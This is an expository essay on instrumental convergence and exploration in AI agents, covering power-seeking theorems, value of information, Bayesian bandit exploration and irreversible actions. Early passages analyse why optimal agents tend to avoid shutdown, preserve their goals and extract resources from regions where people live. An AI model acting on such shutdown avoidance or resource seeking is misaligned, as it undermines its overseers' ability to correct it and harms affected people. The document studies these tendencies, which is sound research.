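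Another of their theorems compares two actions that lead to separate regions. If one region contains a copy of the other, entering the larger region is optimal at least as often, in the same sense of "most". Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so shutting down tends to be optimal less often than the alternatives. If the hallway has three rooms and an off switch, and being off also gets a random reward, switching off is best for only a quarter of goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral dissertation (2022), extends the results from optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions.

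### Options that the agent can't tell apart

These theorems assume a known environment. The best policy from a state depends on what each action actually does, so the robot in the hallway has to know which room is which.

Many options are of little use to an agent that can't tell them apart and has no way of finding out. Suppose ten rooms lie behind unmarked doors and the robot can't look first. It gets 1/2 on average, the same as with one room. If it can choose between the doors and the off switch, a door is the better choice for only half of all goals, compared with ten in eleven when the doors are marked.

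One might try to allow for this by working out the agent's power in each candidate environment and taking the average, but that gives too high a figure. Write w(e) for the probability of environment e, and V(π, e) for what policy π achieves there. The average of the best values is

Σₑ w(e) max_π V(π, e),

but an agent that doesn't know its environment has to choose one policy for all of them, so the most it can expect is

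max_π Σₑ w(e) V(π, e).

The average of the best values is what the agent could expect if someone told it the environment before it chose a policy. The difference between the two quantities is therefore the value of perfect information about the environment. For the two doors, this is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, averaged over goals. Averaging power across environments includes this value even though the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

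The single policy can include gathering information, and the gap shrinks when doing so reduces reward only slightly. If looking lowers the robot's reward by 0.05, and the robot looks whenever that is worthwhile, its average reward is only about 0.045 below that of a fully informed robot.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines power in a way that avoids the problem. He measures an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. When the robot faces two unmarked doors, it can bring about only one lottery, an even chance of x or y. Once it has looked, it can bring about x for certain, y for certain or any mixture of the two.

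Tarsney then asks what an agent with a random goal would choose. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and complete indifference has zero probability. If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the smaller set of lotteries also lies strictly inside the larger one, so that the agent could improve on each lottery in the smaller set in any direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set.

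Free information cannot shrink the set, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. The doors illustrate both results. With two doors, looking lets the robot make either outcome more likely, so any robot that prefers one outcome to the other gains by looking. With the third door, the robot can get z for certain without looking, so a robot that wants z most gains nothing by looking. If robots that gain nothing decide by tossing a coin, five in six robots with random goals will take a free look.

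Tarsney also compares sets of lotteries when neither set contains the other, by relabelling outcomes as Turner and colleagues do. Suppose the robot must choose among twelve unmarked doors and can first read only one of two maps. One map covers two of the doors, and the other covers the remaining ten. Each map gives the robot some lotteries that the other doesn't. But the larger map's set includes a relabelled copy of the smaller map's whole set, so a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger map as the smaller one.

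### Goals that cover the search itself

So far the robot has cared only about which outcome it gets. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that this is too narrow, because a real agent might also care how it spends its time or what it knows, and some goals include a preference for not knowing what the future holds. He therefore draws desires at random over complete descriptions of the world, including what the agent did in it.

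Under his assumptions, random desires are just as likely to favour one act as the other in any single choice between two acts. He concludes that there is no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, better technology, resources or survival. But he finds that agents are biased towards preserving their desires and towards acts that leave less to chance or allow more choices later.

Looking and then choosing a door is a sequence of choices, so some of these biases apply. Suppose the robot's goal assigns separate random utilities to four outcomes, which are getting x or y after looking and getting x or y without looking. A robot that looks gets the better of the first two utilities, while a robot that guesses gets the average of the other two. Looking is better for 17 goals in 24, so Gallow's objection lowers the share of goals for which a free look is better from 100 per cent to 71 per cent,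 which is still a majority.

The true share is probably higher. A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that worlds with features in common shouldn't have unrelated values. A robot that strongly wants x after looking will usually also want x without looking, and the closer the two utilities are, the closer the share gets to 100 per cent.

In this case, both of the other biases favour looking. A robot that looks has more plans to choose from, and one of them, taking x wherever it is, leaves nothing about the outcome to chance. Gallow suspects that cognitive enhancement would often leave more to chance, because an agent can't predict what it will choose once it thinks better. That is plausible for open-ended learning, but a robot about to read a map already knows every possible result and what it would do in each case.

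Another critic objected that none of Gallow's models contains an action resembling the acquisition of technology or resources, and described a long game in which early investments give the agent more control later. Gallow replied that such a game would have two opposing biases, because more plans begin with an investment but those plans are less predictable. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger. His uncertainty seems justified for a long programme of research, though we can calculate the answer for a simple act of looking.

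A reason to stay ignorant can also be shared across goals. In Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent receives 100 paperclips if it was predicted to hand over one paperclip later. An agent that follows evidential decision theory and can't bind itself to a plan will give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, because it expects to end up with nine if it stays ignorant and none if it doesn't. The same reasoning would work if the prize were money or electricity.

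### The spread of actual goals

The 81 per cent figure depends on assuming that utilities are independent and uniform. Tarsney mentions this assumption as one way to get exact probabilities but leaves the calculations to future work. One of his results shows how much can depend on the assumption.

He contrasts agents that are easy to please, which find most outcomes nearly as good as possible, with agents that are hard to please, which find most outcomes nearly worthless. In the example of the ten unmarked doors, a robot that wants only one particular outcome has a 10 per cent chance of finding it by guessing, so looking is worth 0.9. A robot that is happy with anything except one bad outcome has a 90 per cent chance of being satisfied by a guess, so looking is worth only 0.1. If looking reduced the payoff by 0.25, every hard-to-please robot would look and no easy-to-please robot would, although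 neither group favours any outcome in advance.

Tarsney uses goals like these to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of random agents under every distribution he allows. Some pairs of situations can't be ranked without knowing more about the goals. Predicting how large a penalty agents will accept for information also requires knowing more about their goals. An observer who knows nothing about a robot's goal can predict that it will look at two unmarked doors if there is no penalty, but not whether it will accept a penalty of 0.25 to look at ten.

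Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about a given agent by counting possible goals. Suppose an agent gives the shut-down state a reward of 3 and every other state a reward of 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling those rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the rewards it has, which favor shutdown. The shuffled versions matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her, and it isn't just luck that these values aren't reversed.

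In the doors example too, the fact that 81 per cent of random goals favour looking doesn't mean that a trained robot has an 81 per cent chance of looking. But designers rarely build a robot that is indifferent to what it fetches. If they build one to fetch x and hide x behind one of two doors, u(x) and u(y) will be far apart, and the robot will have more reason to look than one with a randomly chosen goal.

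Thorstad also exposes a weakness in counting options by replacing the shut-down state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent will see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting them was a mistake.

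The argument for information is less vulnerable to this trick because it doesn't depend on how many facts there are to learn. A thousand facts that would never change the robot's choice are worth nothing to it, while one fact about the doors is worth |u(x) − u(y)|/2. But Thorstad's objection still applies to the shares in the table, because they depend on how we list the outcomes and spread utilities over them.

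### Looking instead of doing what?

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would help an agent from what it will pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to spend the time it would take to become one. He adds that we can't assume such drawbacks are small for a superintelligent agent, since a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want. Spending a minute reading a map might not matter to one robot but ruin another's plans.

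In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers what it means for an action to promote a goal. If promotion is a matter of probability, he favours a contrastive account, in which doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. For example, cooking and eating people rather than poison would promote almost any goal that a man named Brett might have. This is no reason to fear Brett unless those are his only choices.

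Sharadin applies this to Bostrom's claim about resources. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources would help with almost any goal more than acquiring none, but agents rarely face that choice. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts would be more worrying, but many goals don't benefit from it. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Even for a goal with no natural limit, such as calculating the digits of pi, vast resources may be useful to have but too difficult or risky to pursue.

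The value of information is by definition a comparison between alternatives, which is why adding the third door lowered it. The comparison between extreme and moderate amounts also applies to information. Once the robot knows for certain which door is which, a second map is worth nothing to it, whatever its goal. Sharadin suggests that a guaranteed basic income would give agents less reason to choose extreme wealth over none. Similarly, the robot's designers could remove its reason to look by labelling the doors.

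Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. Counting one grain of sand would promote the goal of counting them all, but acquiring resources usually would not. Looking wouldn't promote the goal of getting x, because a robot that has just looked still doesn't have x. But buying a plane ticket wouldn't promote the goal of being in San Francisco either, so the account seems a poor guide to what agents will do on the way to their goals. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with a probabilistic account.

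### Information compared with resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a result for resources that is similar to the value-of-information theorem. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, and what the agent can do in each depends on the resources it allocates there. More resources only add to the agent's possible actions, so they are never harmful. Now consider a region that the agent doesn't care about, such as one where people live. If the agent can gain more resources there than it uses to extract them, as with solar panels, and the gain would let it achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.

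Their agent is more or less omniscient, so it has nothing to find out. They suggest that agents with limited computing power might have further convergent goals, including learning logical truths that are hard to compute.

The modest claim that having more never hurts an agent is about equally well supported for information and resources, since an agent can ignore what it has learned and leave energy unused. Tarsney calls the argument for resources "a bit more tenuous", but that is because people usually make a stronger claim about resources, that they make an agent better at achieving any end.

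Information is more likely than resources such as money to be useful to any agent that is unsure what to do. If the agent might choose the wrong action, some piece of information would help it, however modest its goal. For example, a person who only wants a stick of gum has no use for a million dollars, but would benefit from knowing which of two shops is open.

It is harder to predict which information an agent will want than which resources it will want. Energy and money serve many purposes, and an agent can often trade one for the other, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can still guess that it might collect them. Information can be useful for only some goals, as a map of two rooms is useless to an agent that cares about neither. Resources can also remain useful after the agent knows what to do. A robot that wants as many paperclips as possible could still use a second battery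 after it has found the workshop, but it may have less reason to explore, although it might keep checking for mistakes.

On the other hand, information can be reused. Suppose the robot faces the same two doors on ten mornings and doesn't see what it has collected until the end. One look is worth ten times as much as it was for a single morning, and the share of goals for which looking is worth a penalty of 0.25 rises from 25 per cent to 90 per cent. But if the robot sees each outcome as soon as it opens a door, it learns from its first guess everything it would have learned by looking. Looking can then prevent only one mistake, so it is worth no more than it was for a single morning.

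## How does a Bayesian agent decide when to explore and when to stop?

In most of the examples so far, a robot could look first and choose afterwards. But often the only way to learn what an action does is to take it. Every action then brings some reward and some information, and the agent may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Computer scientists call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off, where exploitation means taking the action with the highest expected reward given the agent's current beliefs.

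The standard example is a slot machine with several levers, or "arms". Suppose a robot can pull either of two arms and gets a paperclip whenever a pull succeeds. It knows that one arm succeeds 60 per cent of the time. For the other arm, it considers every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, so it expects half a paperclip from a single pull. A robot that only exploited its current knowledge would pull the known arm forever. If the other arm succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the robot would never find out.

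### Beliefs as part of the state

An agent that knows how its environment works can find its best policy by planning. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent moves between states, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities can still plan if it treats its beliefs about them as part of the state, which turns the problem into a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. The robot's surroundings stay the same between pulls but its beliefs change, so having seen one success and two failures on the unknown arm is a different state from having seen two successes and one failure.

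*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, traces the approach to work on "dual control" in the 1960s. In its main version, the agent keeps a count φ(s, a, s′) of how often action a in state s has led to state s′. The counts start above zero, and these starting values represent the agent's prior. The agent's estimate P(s′ | s, a, φ) is the number of times that a in s has led to s′, divided by the number of times it has taken a in s. If V(s, φ) is the most discounted reward it can expect from state s with counts φ, then

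V(s, φ) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, φ) V(s′, φ′)],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount rate, and φ′ is φ with the count for the latest move raised by one. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. A policy that always picks the maximizing action is *Bayes-optimal*. No other policy has a higher expected return under the agent's prior, counting what it will learn on the way.

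Learning matters in this equation because the future value V(s′, φ′) depends on the beliefs the agent will have by then. The equation contains no separate bonus for exploring. As with the map at the junction, information raises the value of an action only if it might change a later choice. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimal exploration therefore reduces only the uncertainty that keeps the agent from higher future returns. The agent can also use existing knowledge by starting with a suitable prior, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists as one of the method's advantages.

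A Bayes-optimal agent usually gets less reward than an agent that knew the environment from the start. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on an unfamiliar track. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times to test how slippery the surface is, which makes the first run slower.

### Three pulls or four

The two-arm example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose future rewards count as much as immediate ones. After a successes and b failures, a robot with a uniform prior estimates the unknown arm's success rate as (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). A success on the first try raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/3.

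With three pulls left, the robot can expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 paperclips from the known arm. If it tries the unknown arm first, it expects 0.5 from that pull, and what happens next depends on the result:

- **After a failure**, its estimate is 1/3, so it switches to the known arm and expects 1.2 from the last two pulls.
- **After a success**, its estimate is 2/3, so it pulls the unknown arm again. Another success raises the estimate to 3/4, and it stays with that arm for the last pull. A failure lowers the estimate to 1/2, and it switches. The last two pulls are worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367.

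Trying the unknown arm is therefore worth 0.5 + (1/2 × 1.2) + (1/2 × 1.367) = 1.783, which is slightly less than 1.8, so the robot shouldn't explore.

With four pulls left, the known arm is worth 2.4. If the robot tries the unknown arm and fails, it takes the known arm for the remaining three pulls and expects 1.8. If it succeeds, it pulls the unknown arm again. If the second pull also succeeds, the last two pulls are worth 0.75 + (0.75 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 0.6) = 1.5. If the second pull fails, they are worth 1.2. So the three pulls after a first success are worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 1.5) + (1/3 × 1.2) = 2.067. Trying the unknown arm is then worth 0.5 + (1/2 × 1.8) + (1/2 × 2.067) = 2.433, which is more than 2.4, so now the robot should explore.

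The first pull of the unknown arm sacrifices 0.1 of a paperclip in both cases. The extra pull tips the balance because it gives the robot one more chance to use good news. The same calculation shows how good the known arm has to be before the robot ignores the unknown one:

| Pulls left | The robot tries the unknown arm if the known arm's success rate is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 |
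| 3 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.616 |

Once the robot switches to the known arm, it never switches back, because pulling that arm gives it no new information and leaves fewer pulls in which to use anything it might learn. With four pulls, a failure on the first pull therefore ends its exploration, even though there is still a 16 per cent chance that the unknown arm is better. If the robot knew the unknown arm's success rate beforehand, it could expect 2.72 paperclips instead of 2.433.

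### Why agents need shortcuts

This method quickly becomes impractical. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* counts |S|ᵗ combinations of state and belief after t steps in an environment where each of |S| states can lead directly to any other. With five states and twenty steps, that is about 95 trillion combinations.

Even the problem of several unknown arms went unsolved for decades. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) quotes Peter Whittle's story that a wartime version so exhausted Allied analysts that somebody suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) credits the breakthrough to John Gittins, who showed in 1979 that an agent can calculate one number for each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest number. An arm's number is the sure payoff that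 would leave the agent indifferent between accepting it and trying the arm, so it resembles the thresholds in the table. This method works only if arms don't change while the agent isn't using them. In most environments an action also moves the agent somewhere else, so the agent can't assess its options separately.

Some methods approximate the Bellman equation directly. An agent can search all the belief states within a few steps and estimate the value of later states, although the search grows exponentially with the number of steps. Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning instead simulates possible futures, drawing one environment from the posterior for each simulation, and approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. Richard Dearden and colleagues proposed adding to each action's expected return an estimate of the most the agent could gain from knowing the action's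 true value. Their method is much quicker, but it looks only one step ahead and can miss information that takes several steps to collect.

Other methods add an exploration bonus, which the exact solution doesn't need. The Bayesian exploration bonus adds β/(1 + n) to the reward for an action, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state and β sets the size of the bonus. The agent then plans as though its beliefs would never change. With high probability, it does nearly as well as a Bayes-optimal agent on all but a limited number of steps. In some environments, however, the bonus shrinks so fast that the agent never finds the policy that is actually best. Methods designed to find that policy typically use a bonus that shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n.

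### Thompson sampling

A simpler substitute is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts as if it were the real one, updates its beliefs and draws again. It explores whenever it draws an environment in which a different action would be best.

In the two-arm example, the robot would draw a success rate for the unknown arm and pull that arm if the rate was above 0.6. The chance of this is 40 per cent at first, 16 per cent after one failure and 6.4 per cent after two. Exploration becomes rarer as evidence builds, but its probability never reaches zero. If the robot draws a new rate before each pull, these chances don't depend on how many pulls are left. On its last pull, when learning is useless, it would still pull an untried arm 40 per cent of the time and lose 0.04 of a paperclip on average.

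In more complicated environments, an agent may need many steps to find out whether a policy works. Leike's version therefore draws an environment and follows the best policy for it for a whole *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which only a small fraction of the total discounted reward remains. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps account for 99 per cent of the total discount weight.

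Leike explains informally why this works. Some environments the agent might draw have a best policy that also does well in the actual environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others predict higher rewards than the actual environment can deliver, and the agent gathers evidence against them when its rewards fall short. The rest predict rewards that are too low, and the agent may not discover this by following their best policies. But it still draws environments of the first kind from time to time, and the higher rewards it then receives are evidence against the pessimistic ones.

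Thompson sampling can still explore far too much. In an example adapted from Leike, arm 1 gives a reward of 0.99 on every pull, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. With 100 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with arm 1 and loses a total of 1 compared with an agent that knew the best arm. Thompson sampling tries the other arms one after another and loses about 50.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports a result by Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala that seems much more favourable to Thompson sampling. In problems with two arms, Thompson sampling picks the worse arm, on average, at most twice as often as the policy that minimises such mistakes. But this measure ignores the size of each mistake. In Leike's example, Thompson sampling beats the Bayes-optimal agent on this measure, with about 50 wrong pulls to 100, because every pull of arm 1 counts as wrong even though it sacrifices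 only 0.01.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Another approach starts from *knowledge-seeking agents*, which care only about learning. Laurent Orseau introduced them in 2011. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of several theoretical agents, gives reasons for studying them. They don't depend on an arbitrary reward signal, since how much an agent has learned is objective once its hypotheses and prior are fixed. They also face no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because they only explore.

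An *information-seeking* agent maximizes expected information gain. If w(ν) is its probability for environment ν before some observations h, and w(ν | h) is its probability afterwards, then the information gain is

Σ_ν w(ν | h) log [w(ν | h)/w(ν)].

Information gain is zero if the observations leave all the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the probabilities change more. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. An *entropy-seeking* agent instead prefers observations that it finds hard to predict. It behaves the same as an agent that seeks information gain when the candidate environments involve no chance, but random noise such as coin tosses can distract it indefinitely.

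In the two-arm example, the first pull of the unknown arm has an expected information gain of about 0.28 bits, while a pull of the known arm has none. An information-seeking robot would therefore choose the unknown arm however few pulls were left. Even after ten straight failures, when the robot would expect only one success in twelve, it would pull the arm again because the expected information gain would still be about 0.05 bits. The robot would be very bad at making paperclips, but its beliefs would become very accurate. An agent that maximizes reward learns to predict the results of what it does. Leike notes that knowledge-seeking agents also learn what would have happened if they had acted differently.

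Tor Lattimore's *BayesExp* calculates how much information it could expect to gain over the effective horizon. If that amount is above a threshold, it follows the information-seeking policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so ever smaller expected gains can trigger exploration.

*Inq*, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the agent that Cohen and colleagues presented in 2019. It also combines reward-seeking with information-seeking, but it decides at random, at every step, whether to explore. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of them the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain from its starting point. Its probability of taking the next step of a given expedition is

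min {1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. The probability is thus proportional to what the agent expects to learn, up to a cap. The caps ensure that the probabilities never add up to more than 1, and they make long expeditions rare. Inq also considers continuing expeditions that could have begun a few steps earlier, so that it has some chance of completing each one.

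An agent that can gain only a finite amount of information will explore less and less under either rule. An agent that considers 100 environments equally likely, for instance, can expect to gain at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, in total. Inq's prior covers infinitely many environments, but Cohen and colleagues choose it so that the expected total gain is still finite. They prove that Inq's probability of exploring therefore goes to zero.

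### Learning to act optimally in the end

Theorists often judge such agents by whether they eventually do as well as possible. Let V* be the highest value any policy could achieve in the actual environment from the agent's current position, and V the value of the agent's own policy from there. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in a given class, the gap V* − V goes to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1. The usual class is all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

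An agent can be weakly optimal without being strongly optimal. For example, an agent might choose between one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, and pull the worse arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. By step 1,024 it has made only eleven mistakes, and the average gap keeps shrinking, so it is weakly optimal. But the gap jumps back up whenever a mistake is due, to at least 0.1 at a discount rate of 0.9, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.

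Both standards require a lot of exploration. Leike argues that in general environments an agent must explore infinitely often, and for a whole effective horizon each time, because a course of action that failed earlier might succeed later. Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal for all computable environments. A randomized policy can explore less and less often without ever stopping. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability goes to zero, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million steps.

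Exploring at random times isn't enough by itself. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to 1, so the agent can expect to test the opportunity only about once, ever. This is why Inq ties its exploration to what it expects to learn.

| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee for computable environments |
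|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | When the environment it draws calls for a different action | The expected gap goes to zero, but not strongly optimal |
| BayesExp | When expected information gain exceeds a falling threshold | Weakly optimal, if the horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | At random, in proportion to expected information gain up to a cap | Strongly optimal, if the horizon stays bounded |

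Leike proved the result for Thompson sampling but left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal. In Leike's example of why it isn't strongly optimal, the agent occasionally starts down a path that turns out to be poor and must then follow it for a full horizon. Inq avoids this because it never commits to finishing an expedition. Cohen and colleagues point out that if Inq were repeatedly locked into long expeditions, its value would plunge infinitely often. Inq's approach still looks inefficient, since an m-step expedition requires m separate random decisions to continue.

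Knowledge-seeking agents can also meet the stronger standard if we measure the gap in knowledge instead of reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent are strongly optimal in this sense in all deterministic computable environments.

### When a Bayes-optimal agent stops for good

A Bayes-optimal agent may satisfy neither standard, because it can have good reason to stop exploring while it is still uncertain. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a simple example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The uncertain action gives a reward of 0 before some step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the uncertain action never giving a reward. It spreads the other half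 over the possible starting steps, with a probability of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) for step i (1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on). The discount rate is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

An agent that never tests the uncertain action gets a value of 0.5. Suppose it tests the action once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 the action yields reward, and the agent can take it forever, for a value of 1. With probability 3/4 it yields none, and the agent takes the safe action from then on, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Testing therefore has an expected value of 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.45) = 0.5875, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early.

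Now suppose the agent tests the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later steps had a combined prior probability of 1/204, compared with 102/204 for never, so the probability of never rises to 102/103. If the action never pays, another test brings the agent's value down to at most 0.45. Even if every other possibility were worth the maximum of 1, a policy that included another test would be worth at most

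(102/103 × 0.45) + (1/103 × 1) ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 available from the safe action. The same holds at every later step, so the agent never tests again.

The same bound rules out further tests after any failure at step 9 or later, not just at step 100, so a Bayes-optimal agent can run at most ten failed tests in its life. A more patient agent may test for longer. At a discount rate of 0.99, the bound rules out further tests only after a failure at step 99 or later.

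The agent may lose a lot of reward by stopping. If the uncertain action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 500, the agent will still take the safe action and get 1/2 at every step. Nothing it sees will correct the mistake, because it already predicts the results of the safe action perfectly. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect" and proved that it is unavoidable for agents that consider all computable environments. For every Bayes-optimal agent of this kind, there is some environment in which its value eventually stays 1/2 below the best possible.

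Stopping is still rational, because the agent estimates that the chance of another test ever helping is too small to justify the sacrifice. Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable, partly because they prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated in sufficiently dangerous environments.

A Bayes-optimal agent does explore enough in some environments. Hutter proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon keeps growing and it knows that its environment has finitely many states and that it can always return to each of them. As the horizon grows, a full round of exploration takes up a shrinking share of the future that the agent cares about.

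A prior can prevent exploration from the start. Leike constructs "dogmatic" priors that give a high probability to environments in which any departure from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as that policy brings some minimum reward, the agent never departs from it, so it never collects evidence against this belief. For example, if the policy correctly predicts only every third binary digit, the agent keeps scoring one third, although it could score a half by guessing. This result applies even to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers all computable environments.

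### What this means for a convergent drive

None of these calculations depends on what the robot is making, so agents with very different goals can have the same reasons to start and stop exploring. When an agent explores depends on how much time it has left, how heavily it discounts the future, what it already believes and what else it could be doing. For example, with four pulls left, the robot tries the unknown arm if the known arm succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but not if it succeeds 62 per cent.

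So someone who knows only that an agent has some goal can reasonably expect it to explore more in a new environment than in a familiar one, but can't infer that it will keep exploring. The exception is an agent that loses nothing by exploring. If the safe action in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's example gave no reward, for instance, the agent could test the uncertain action at every step, much as Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

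Exploration may also persist if there is always more to gain from it. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, describe an environment in which rewards have no upper limit and an agent can always increase the rate at which it collects them by learning more. The optimal agent there never loses its tendency to explore. For this to happen, the benefit of new discoveries has to keep pace with what the agent gives up to make them. Suppose each day of study permanently adds one paperclip to a robot's daily output, but the robot makes none while studying. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, it has no reason to study further once it makes nine a day, even though it could always learn more. Scientific and technological research might resemble either case, depending on whether discoveries become harder to make or less useful.

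BayesExp, Inq and knowledge-seeking agents explore beyond this point only because their designers gave them a goal or a rule that requires it. After the failed test at step 100, Inq would still occasionally test the uncertain action, and by its own estimate each test would lower its expected value by at least 0.044.

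## Why is exploration dangerous when actions cannot be undone?

In the examples so far, an agent whose test failed lost only a little reward because it could go back to the safe action. Some actions can't be undone. A robot that drives off a pier to measure the water's depth will learn the depth but won't be able to use that information. When a choice is permanent, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to hold back as well as to experiment.

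### The value of waiting

Economists studied this problem through the choice of whether to develop land now or later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that a planner who expects to learn more about the value of a wilderness should be slower to develop it, because nobody can restore it afterwards. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year and named the result the "irreversibility effect".

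Suppose that building on a piece of land yields 1 immediately. Later it yields another 4 in world A, or −3 in world B, where the wilderness turns out to have been valuable. The two worlds are equally likely. Waiting yields nothing now, but the planner can still build later and get 4 in world A or −3 in world B.

| Choice | World A | World B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 5 | −2 | 1.5 |
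| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Wait, learn which world it is, build only in A | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A planner should build now if they expect to learn nothing, but wait if they expect to find out which world it is, even though waiting gives up the immediate payment of 1. Economists call the value that learning adds to waiting *quasi-option value*, and here it is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The planner doesn't have to dislike risk to prefer waiting, because the comparison uses only averages.

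The result depends on how permanent the building is. If the planner could restore the land in world B at a cost of k, building now would be worth 3 − k/2, so waiting would be better only if k were more than 2. The news must also be fairly reliable. Suppose the planner gets a report that is right with probability p in each world, and builds only when the report favours building. Waiting is then worth (7p − 3)/2, which is more than the 1.5 from building now only if the report is right more than six times in seven. Waiting can also be irreversible, because a rival may take the land in the meantime. If the chance of that is more than one in four, the planner should build now even if perfect news is on its way.

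The argument for waiting also assumes that the information will arrive whatever the planner does. Suppose instead that only building reveals which world it is, but that the planner can start with a tenth of the land. Building there yields 0.15 on average. The planner can then build on the rest only in world A, which adds 1.8 on average. The total of 1.95 is much better than building everywhere at once, and almost as good as waiting when the information arrives on its own. The prospect of learning therefore favours waiting if the information will come anyway, and a small experiment if it won't.

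### Why learning theory assumes that agents can recover

A *trap* is a state or set of states from which an agent cannot return to the rest of the environment. Cohen and colleagues call an environment *ergodic* if a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other with probability 1. An ergodic environment has no traps, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, covers only ergodic environments. One reason is that theorists often judge a learning method by its *regret*, the expected gap between the total reward it collects and what the best policy would collect from the start. A good method's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step goes to zero.

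When an environment can contain traps, no method can guarantee low regret. Leike illustrates this with two environments taken from Hutter. In the first, the agent's first action decides its whole future. Going left gives a reward of 0 at every step, and going right gives a reward of 1. In the second, the two directions are swapped. After m steps, an agent that went left has a regret of m in the first environment, and an agent that went right has the same regret in the second. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of m/2 in both. The agent can't avoid this regret by learning, because it gets evidence about which environment it is in only after it has made the irreversible choice.

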